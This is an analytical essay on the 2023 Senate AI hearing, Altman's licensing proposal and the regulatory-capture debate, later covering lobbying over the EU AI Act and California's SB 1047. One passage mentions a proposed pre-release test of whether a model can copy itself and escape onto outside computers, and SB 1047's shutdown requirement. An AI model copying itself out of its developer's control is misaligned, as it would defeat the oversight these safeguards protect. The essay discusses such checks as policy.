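# Senator Durbin's remark on AI companies asking to be regulated, and the dispute over regulatory capture

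## The May 2023 hearing and what Durbin said

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large corporations pleading with senators to regulate them. Critics soon objected that licensing would protect OpenAI and a handful of other established companies from newcomers. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

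The dispute is partly about the companies' motives and partly about what their rules would do, and the effects may not match the motives. An executive can sincerely want a rule that happens to keep rivals out, or ask out of pure self-interest for one that ends up protecting the public.

### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law planned the session as the first of a series. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. He then said that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

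Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies but was better known as a critic of the field's methods, and he testified as a scientist. Durbin's remark about large corporations therefore applied only to Altman and Montgomery.

Senators expressed regret over social media throughout the morning. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" and that children had suffered as a result. Chris Coons of Delaware said senators must not act so late again. Durbin noted that the week before, his committee had unanimously passed four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue that had gone almost two decades without attention. This regret helps explain the reception Altman got, which TIME contrasted with the antagonistic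 hearings that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Jack Dorsey of Twitter and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok had sat through. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, even asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

### Durbin's words and Section 230

When his turn came to question the witnesses, Durbin called the day historic. He said he could not recall seeing people who spoke for large corporations or other private bodies "come before us and plead with us to regulate them." Many senators, he said, had built careers on the opposite idea, that the economy thrives if government "gets the hell out of the way." He was instead hearing a "stop me before I innovate again" message, a play on the stock plea of the compulsive criminal, and he wondered aloud how Congress would act on it.

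He turned next to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which he blamed for much of what had gone wrong online. *Twitter, Facebook, Google Heads Testify on Section 230 and Local Journalism* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, describes the law as giving platforms broad immunity for what other people post and immunity for their own policies on removing or moderating posts. Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, made the senators' complaint most harshly, describing a case in which a mother tells a company three times that bullies are using its app against her child. The company ignores her, the child dies by suicide, and the mother cannot sue.

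Durbin asked Altman what could be learned from Section 230 about liability for AI, which injured people enforce by suing after they are harmed. Altman said he did not yet know the right answer, and that responsibility should fall on developers, on businesses that build on their models and on users. He did not claim Section 230's protection for OpenAI or propose a replacement. He was much more definite about licensing, under which a company needs government permission that officials can later withdraw.

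Durbin then said that the government had given online platforms breathing space as a new industry, and that he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. "Me, either," said Altman. The next question, to Montgomery, was why a major company like IBM would come and say "Please regulate us," and how that differed from the past. She answered that public trust was IBM's "license to operate." She also said that IBM had been calling for AI regulation for years and that this was "not a new position." IBM, one of the companies Durbin was describing, thus gave the first evidence against his sense of novelty a few minutes after he spoke.

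### What each witness asked for

Durbin used the word "plead," but Altman had said in his opening statement only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements. He was more specific when Kennedy told the witnesses to name two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licence of any company that broke the safety standards. He wanted those standards to include tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted independent experts to audit the results, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the only judge of them.

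Altman left open the threshold above which the rule would apply. He told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest measure would be the amount of computing that goes into a model. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could license so vast a technology, Altman said the scheme was meant for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, and not for what models could do in 2023. His licence would therefore have put little immediate constraint on the products OpenAI was selling.

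Marcus modelled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. He argued that before a company introduces a system to 100 million people, outside scientists should review the case that its benefits outweigh its harms. He also asked for an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them, and for public funding of research on trustworthy AI. In answer to Durbin, he called for a Cabinet-level organisation, arguing that the risks were too many and too technical for existing agencies to handle piecemeal.

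Montgomery disagreed with both men on the main point. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest, and no regulation of "the technology itself." Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public. Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology. "I don't think so," she said. Asked about licences, she allowed that some tools might need one. Later, Cory Booker of New Jersey pressed her on whether she could at least imagine needing a specialised agency, and she said she could.

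OpenAI and IBM were therefore asking for quite different things. A licence for models binds the developers who train them, while a rule about uses also applies to businesses that use AI, such as a bank screening borrowers or an employer sorting applicants. Much of the coverage reported that AI companies asked for regulation, which leaves out whom the regulation would have burdened.

### Three ways regulation could fail

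Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency to regulate AI, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman mentioned losing ground to China, then said that regulators should not impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving room for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects.

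Marcus agreed and called the problem regulatory capture. He used the term for the same fear about small firms, which became central to the argument against licensing later in 2023. He also feared that government might "make it appear as if we are doing something" while nothing really happens. He compared this to greenwashing, in which companies advertise environmental virtue without changing their business.

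Hawley, the Missouri Republican who was the subcommittee's senior minority member, distrusted regulatory agencies in general. He said they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," and that this had been happening for a hundred years. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, described how an agency can be captured without bribery if it lacks the money and scientific expertise to check what companies tell it. "You guys will run circles around them," he told the witnesses.

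These are separate failures, and fixing one may not fix the others. A threshold that spares small firms, as Altman suggested, would address the uneven burden. It would not stop a company above the threshold from influencing the officials who supervise it, or make a weak safety test stricter. Even an entirely honest agency could drive small developers out by enforcing an expensive rule exactly as written.

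Hawley suggested that, instead of creating the agency, Congress give anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue, including in class actions. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Under such a law, companies would have no single regulator to win over. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could not already sue OpenAI, though he agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits but thought they were too slow, since a case can last a decade or more, and poorly suited to harms such as mass misinformation, where no single false statement accounts for the damage. Blumenthal suggested that IBM's proposal for a duty of reasonable care fitted Hawley's idea, and Montgomery said that was "exactly right."

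As the hearing closed, Blumenthal said he had seen other industries claim to favour rules, "but not those rules," and then dislike every rule anyone proposed. He sensed that these witnesses were different, and called their willingness "genuine and authentic." Marcus, who was sitting beside Altman, had already said for the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent in person in a way that it was not on television, though Marcus later changed his mind.

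Both men were judging demeanour, which is weak evidence about a company. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, personal greed. But it is little evidence of what OpenAI's investors would want once a rule threatened to cost them money. Marcus himself had warned in his opening statement that "missions drift," pointing to OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. Olson (2023), in *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same history, arguing that a man who had turned a nonprofit into a for-profit company might drop his support for regulation too. She also pointed out that Altman risked very little by agreeing, because Congress would probably pass nothing. Blumenthal's test requires a specific proposed rule, and in May 2023 no senator had presented OpenAI with a licensing bill.

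### Earlier requests for regulation

Durbin was reporting his own memory, and as a statement about that memory the remark is hard to fault. As history it is wrong.

The clearest counterexample comes from Durbin's own committee. On 17 November 2020, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "we need a more active role for governments and regulators" (*Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, 2020). He asked Congress to update Section 230, which Durbin cited in 2023 as the product of the old hands-off attitude. Dorsey joined him, according to *How much reform does Big Tech really want?* (Abril, 2020). Zuckerberg had already told senators in April 2018 that he was open to the "right" regulation, according to PBS's *Zuckerberg says Facebook is open to regulation* (2018). In February 2020, Fortune (2020) said the company had lobbied for years against tough rules and was now "pleading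 for new rules for the good of its business," using the same verb Durbin used in 2023.

Facebook had something to gain from regulation. In his op-ed that month, *Big Tech Needs More Regulation*, Zuckerberg (2020) argued that regulation might hurt Facebook in the near term but would help it in the long run, because people would not trust technology without standards they thought legitimate. He also conceded that rules restricting data sharing could hurt small businesses and "inadvertently advantage larger companies." ProMarket's *The Only Regulation That Mark Zuckerberg Likes Is No Regulation* argued that Facebook wanted rules nobody could enforce, which would leave its immunity and market power as they were. This is similar to Marcus's worry about a show of action.

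Coons gave another counterexample at the 2023 hearing when he said Congress had failed to deliver on data privacy "even though industry has been asking us to regulate data privacy."

Outside social media, the nearest precedent came just over a year earlier, on 9 February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, testified before the Senate Agriculture Committee. *Senate Ag Committee Digital Asset Hearing*, a summary by the securities industry association SIFMA, reports that he asked for a more prominent role for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and had only limited powers over direct trading in cryptocurrency. Durbin belonged to the committee, but its official record of the hearing, *Examining Digital Assets* (2023), does not list him among the senators present.

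Bankman-Fried later championed a bill that would have given the CFTC more money and more authority over the crypto industry. Schwartz (2022), in *'We can't regulate this out of existence'*, reported that FTX at the same time had a proposal pending at the commission to let customers trade with money borrowed directly from FTX instead of through a broker. The company was asking Congress to strengthen an agency whose approval it was seeking, and whose chair had met Bankman-Fried ten times. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. On 1 December, less than six months before the AI hearing, Durbin attended as the Agriculture Committee questioned the CFTC chair about the collapse, and mentioned that a reporter had just told him Bankman-Fried had contributed to his campaign.

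The FTX case does not show that the regulator gave in. The chair testified that the commission was not close to deciding on the proposal and still had "more questions than answers." He also said the bill would have dealt with poor record keeping and with companies mixing customers' money with their own. The bill might therefore have protected Bankman-Fried's customers, whatever his reasons for backing it.

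Tobacco is a less direct comparison because the evidence concerns private planning, not a plea to Congress. In 1999 Philip Morris was fighting the Food and Drug Administration's claim to authority over cigarettes. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*, a study of documents made public through litigation, found that the company was also preparing for regulation. An internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, and the company saw a chance to influence the rules for reduced-harm products.

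When Congress did give the agency authority over tobacco in 2009, the law included strong preemption, meaning that federal rules override state rules on the same subject. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical analysis of the law, calls preemption a key strategy of the tobacco industry and gives the example of fire-safe cigarettes. The industry had blocked federal action on them, and states were able to require them only because no federal law prevented it. A company can therefore benefit from a federal law because it blocks state laws.

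Technology companies had generally asked for rules after their products caused an outcry, as Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) observed, but in May 2023 AI companies were asking much earlier. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months when Altman testified, while Facebook was more than a decade old and already in trouble over leaked data and Russian interference when Zuckerberg first testified to Congress. Altman's request also went further than Zuckerberg's. When Graham asked whether the threat of being put out of business would give companies an incentive to behave, Altman answered that an agency should clearly have that power.

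## The 2023 argument over licensing

Within weeks of the hearing, economists, investors and AI researchers were arguing that the licence Altman proposed would benefit OpenAI more than the public. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published the week of the hearing, criticized Altman for not explaining how licensing would work, and quoted the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who was "a little perplexed by what he's proposing." Much of the argument was therefore about licences in general and what a company in OpenAI's position could gain from one.

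### How a licence can help the company that asks for it

The simplest way large firms gain from licensing is through fixed costs. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year in tests, audits, security and lawyers. A firm earning $2 billion a year spends 0.5% of its revenue on the licence, while a firm earning $20 million spends 50% and may have to sell itself or stop building models. The small firm is hurt because the cost is the same for everyone. A fee of 0.5% of revenue would still cost the large firm $10 million, but would cost the small one only $100,000.

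Delay hurts newcomers too. The economist Joshua Gans pointed out that a startup would have to tell potential investors that its product still needed a licence, which meant risk and waiting. This limits how much investors can hope to make, so some startups never get started. An established firm also has to wait, but it can sell its older products in the meantime.

Officials would also have to decide who qualifies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into a working definition is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and is sometimes technically infeasible. Blumenthal's worry about outmatched regulators applies here too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, notes that officials get their expertise from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. The tests might then resemble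 what the leading labs already do, even if nobody set out to rig them.

Licensing is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A licence that the government can withdraw is useful only if the developer still controls the model. OpenAI can change or switch off a model that customers reach through its servers, but a developer that has released its weights cannot recall the copies or watch what people do with them. A licence that required monitoring or recall would therefore amount to a ban on open weights above the threshold, even if the law never mentioned them. Supporters of licensing instead conclude that, because nobody can take back a dangerous model after its weights are released, the only useful check is one before release.

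### What a threshold changes

This assumes that the small firm needs a licence. If the law exempts it, the firm earning $20 million pays nothing while the one earning $2 billion still pays its 0.5%, so the rule slightly favours the newcomer.

Altman's main answer to his critics was that models below a capability threshold should be left alone. He said so in a 2023 post on X, where he also called regulatory capture bad. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever six days after the hearing, said companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." He had been a little less lenient in the Senate, where he said of startups and open-source projects, "We still need them to comply with things," according to Fortune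 (2023).

However, the exemption may not last if training becomes cheaper. In June 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, noted in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training an image classifier to a given level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of training language models fell at the same rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. The firm earning $20 million could then afford to build such a model. If the threshold were a fixed level of capability, the firm would cross it and owe the full $10 million a year.

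As an example of how far costs had already fallen, they cited Falcon, an open-source language model trained on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, at what they estimated was under $1 million. At the cloud prices they quoted, from $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, the training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so they assumed either a price near the low end or a bulk discount. A small company could afford even the higher figure.

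Other kinds of threshold become outdated in different ways. If the law sets the threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, better algorithms let a small firm build a more capable model without crossing it. The firm stays exempt, but a dangerous model may go unchecked. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let smaller firms afford enough operations to cross the threshold. A revenue threshold would continue to exempt small firms, including any that had built a dangerous model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that the experts who took part were still divided on what role training compute should play.

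### Stigler, Yandle and the bootleggers

The economist George Stigler supplied the classic theory behind the critics' suspicion in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit, whereas most people assumed that governments imposed it to protect the public. Industries use regulation partly to control the entry of new competitors. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Such arrangements survive politically because each protected firm gains a great deal, while each customer loses too little to fight them.

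Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that most commentators on AI use the term capture in Stigler's sense. Later scholars have widened the term to include companies that lobby for weaker rules. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so lobbying for a good law does not qualify.

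Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how a rule that serves private interests can attract sincere support. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed legal sellers for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

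Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, in a section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI." Fortune reported in July that he used Prohibition as his example instead of Sunday closing laws. He described the bootleggers as "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected" and said they would end up in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors."

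Yandle's theory explains how a coalition forms, but it does not show whether the Baptists are right. OpenAI's interest in a licence is no more evidence that powerful models are safe than bootleggers' support for Sunday closing is evidence that alcohol is harmless. Andreessen also had money at stake, since a licence could make the startups he funds less valuable. For this reason, Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including Andreessen's.

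### The critics and their answers

Samuel Crombie, a former Microsoft AI product manager, and Jack Nicastro of the Foundation for Economic Education later made the bluntest version of the economic argument. They wrote for Econlib that instead of relying on costly innovation, OpenAI could "reduce the number of firms entering the market by government fiat." They quoted a summary of Altman's proposal and restated it as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry."

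They are right that OpenAI had an incentive to want barriers. But their essay infers the motive from the incentive without further evidence, and it never addresses the exemption for smaller models, the strongest part of Altman's defence. They also concede that the capital needed to train a large model already makes entry difficult, and they give no figures for how much a licence would add to that difficulty.

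Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and had taught Altman at Stanford, was more worried about open source. He told The Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were stoking fears of human extinction. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported the reaction to his remarks. Ng called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), though he accepted that some thoughtful regulation might be necessary.

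Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped found the field, took this as a charge against everyone who feared extinction. He called it a conspiracy theory and said it did not fit with his leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. That is a good defense of himself, but it does little to clear companies that shared his fears and also sold AI.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge more carefully. In a 29 October post that DailyAI reproduced, he named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." He thought Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, were only "inadvertently helping" them. In Yandle's terms, which LeCun did not use, the scientists were the Baptists and the chief executives were the bootleggers. But Meta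 was releasing open-weight models, so it had as clear an interest in defeating a licence as OpenAI might have had in getting one.

Kapoor and Narayanan said less about motives. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that stopping them would take increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres as training became cheaper. They thought licensing would delay them by a few years at most. It would also concentrate the industry, and when thousands of apps depend on one model, a single security flaw affects them all. If employers all used the same hiring model, an applicant it rejected could be turned away everywhere.

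The two complaints are in some tension, because a law that anyone can evade will not give incumbents much protection. Both can be right only if honest startups obey the law and criminals do not, which is possible but would need evidence. And a delay of a few years might be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make models safer.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He warned that strict licensing would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways," and that society would be safer if many people could study AI and use it to defend themselves. He was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gave the main argument for checks before release: dangerous abilities can appear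 unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. If so, lawsuits and recalls may come too late. Howard's objection is strongest where defenders gain as much from a model as attackers do. It is weaker where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and Carson Ezell take pre-release approval seriously but see problems with it. Their 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*, examines the comparison with drug regulation. Under what they call approval regulation, a company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. They thought a simple version would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are too uncertain to assign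 sensible odds. A regulator could therefore block a safe newcomer as easily as it could approve a dangerous incumbent.

Other critics complained that Altman was asking for too little. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, noticed that the exemption for models below the threshold also covered what OpenAI was already selling. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023), she read the company as refusing ordinary product regulation, including audits, while accepting a large burden on the most advanced work because it was "already in the lead." OpenAI did say that the risks of current systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely approaches to them seemed appropriate. Bryson was therefore objecting to the same threshold that answers Andreessen, and moving it to satisfy either of them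 would make the other's complaint worse.

### What interviews and Europe's privacy law can show

These arguments rest mostly on incentives. Wei and colleagues sought something closer to evidence in 17 interviews with AI policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mainly in the United States, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what the companies wanted and showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

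Most of the experts feared that the companies would get weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed attempts to use AI policy against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. An executive at a think tank thought companies were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because their products were not yet commercially successful. An economist said regulatory barriers to entry did not apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." As in the earlier illustration, a company that can spend $1 billion on training will hardly notice another $10 million. This supports Altman's argument if the threshold stays near the frontier, but much less if it ends up covering models that cost $2 million.

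Most of the interviewees also did not think that US policy had already been captured, although they were concerned about industry's influence. They named agenda-setting as an important channel in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. A company with that kind of influence may not need to ask for a barrier to entry, because it can steer officials towards distant risks or towards adopting its own safety practices as the default standard.

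The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, when no general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, but it cannot measure how a licence would affect competition. The researchers also found their small sample of experts partly through lists and referrals, so 15 out of 17 is not a reliable estimate for the whole profession. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some support to the experts' lack of concern about moats. Although it opposes a central AI regulator and warns about capture, it describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades.

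The nearest evidence on how regulation affects competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for visitors in the European Union had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, though it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

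This shows that a rule meant to protect the public can strengthen the largest firms, at least for a while. But the GDPR covers businesses of almost every size, whereas Altman's licence would have exempted most developers. The study also measured which vendors websites chose, not whether new companies could enter the market. Cautious customers may still behave similarly under licensing. A hospital choosing between a famous developer with a government licence and a small one that is exempt might well pick the famous one. The small firm would then lose the sale because it had no licence, even though the exemption saved it compliance costs.

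### Motive, effect and three readings

Google and Facebook could gain from the GDPR without wanting it, and a licensing requirement could likewise entrench OpenAI even if its request for one was sincere. A plan meant to hold back competitors can also benefit the public. In an October 2022 email, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a free model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. One reason he gave was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded." The email came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman and is quoted in Willison (2026).

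The email shows that Altman was thinking about his rivals' funding seven months before he testified. It does not show that he wanted a licence for that reason, since the method he had in mind was to give a model away. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was similarly frank in 2023 about why the company no longer shared its work openly. Fortune reported that he thought open-sourcing powerful AI would come to look unwise, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for keeping the work closed. Neither man's statements settle his motive, because people can fear a technology and also want to beat their competitors at building it.

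Companies' responses to actual proposed rules are better evidence. If OpenAI or another lab sincerely wants regulation, it should back binding rules that could hurt its business, such as a required outside test that its next model might fail, or a rule letting a regulator delay a profitable release. It should keep backing them after the hearings are over. It could still oppose a badly drafted bill, but it should be able to say what it would accept instead.

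A company seeking an advantage will back rules that burden its rivals more than itself. It would favor high fixed costs and conditions that open-weight developers cannot meet, and would have little reason to defend an exemption for small firms once they became a threat. One congressional staffer turned expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up.

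Or the company may mainly want goodwill and a place in policy discussions, in which case it will praise regulation in general and resist particular bills, especially strict ones that look likely to pass. Support in principle requires almost nothing of the company and can be useful for years. The Washington Examiner's *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation* suggested that regulation could also help if parents, schools or local governments tried to keep a product out, because the company could answer that the product was already regulated and must therefore be safe. The article listed earlier industries that had lobbied for rules on themselves, including toymakers and the big meat packers of Theodore Roosevelt's time.

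The same company can fit more than one of these descriptions. Its safety researchers may want a strict test while its lobbyists try to soften it, and its chief executive may believe in a rule more easily because it hurts a competitor. Both a sincere company and a scheming one would support a costly licence that was even more expensive for rivals, so supporting one reveals little about a company's motives. A large developer's support for a bill that exempts small developers and imposes real costs only on the largest reveals much more, because a company that wanted only an advantage would have no reason to support it.

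## What the companies did when rules were proposed, 2023 to 2025

### Europe's AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying over regulation in Europe almost a year before Altman testified in the Senate. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described records of this lobbying that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

The draft AI Act sorted AI systems by risk. European officials were considering whether general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT's precursor GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, should count as "high risk." That label would have brought strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The developer would have had to meet them even if most customers used the model for harmless things.

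Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent them a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that chose a risky use rather than on those that built the general model. OpenAI also opposed an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions for minor uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check. It also asked to be allowed to make urgent safety updates without waiting for officials to reassess the system.

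The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023. It no longer included the wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, or the amendment OpenAI disliked. Developers of "foundation models" got a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material, and OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But larger companies had asked for much the same thing, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate.

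In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

A company hoping to use regulation as a barrier had some reason to welcome the high-risk label, since small developers of general-purpose models would have faced the same paperwork with far less money, but OpenAI fought it. This did not break a promise, because the white paper came eight months before the hearing and Altman never offered to license models like GPT-3. Still, a Commission source said of the June 2022 meeting that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." Of the three readings, the one that fits best is that OpenAI praises regulation in general and resists specific rules when they are proposed.

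### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill much closer to what Altman had described. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models given substantial further training at a cost of more than $10 million.

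Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms," such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue them. The bill did not require official approval before a model's release, which was the part of Altman's licensing proposal that had alarmed his critics.

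The $100 million condition also dealt with the problem of falling costs that Kapoor and Narayanan had raised. A small firm that could one day train the same model for less than that would stay exempt, however many operations the training took. A state agency could change the computing threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold would change only with inflation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer of OpenAI (2024), wrote to Wiener to oppose it. He supported its focus on safety but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and "a patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according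 to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, since Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, though he did not call the rules too strict.

Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and pay for AI education. None would have required OpenAI to do anything. A company that opposes one safety law because it prefers another should be able to name the law it prefers, but Kwon named only the level of government that should pass it.

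Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though the company was not certain. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected the bill to burden Anthropic and the other large labs while "largely exempting smaller players."

Anthropic had first asked for changes, including removing a new state division that would have issued guidance to developers. Six days before the letter, a State Assembly committee passed amendments that responded partly to Anthropic's requests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Amodei estimated that the amended bill was halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted. He still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred.

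This is better evidence of sincerity than anything OpenAI did that year, because Anthropic accepted audits and possible lawsuits under a law that spared small competitors. It is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Amodei noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety policies like the ones the bill required. Anthropic would therefore have had less new work than large rivals without such a policy. OpenAI's existing policy also makes its opposition harder to explain by cost alone, although the bill would have tied a company's legal responsibility for a disaster to the quality of its policy.

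Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google wrote that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta's Rob Sherman complained in June of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of safety tests for which no benchmarks existed, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The final text required a shutdown switch only for copies under the developer's control, but it also required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe. This was a real problem for Meta, which could do little about copies of Llama, its open-weight model, once people had downloaded them.

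Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's investment firm, argued on 2 August that the bill would end up "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech." It wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers," while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. This is the fixed-cost argument again, and it holds only if the bill covers startups.

The firm's evidence that the bill would cover startups was weak. It pointed out that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, not everything a company had raised. It also listed three models that already exceeded 3×10^25 operations, the bill's limit for further training: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But the listed figures were for the models' original training, and none of the three came from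 a startup. The letter's complaint that the limit for further training had no minimum cost was better founded, and the final text added a minimum of $10 million.

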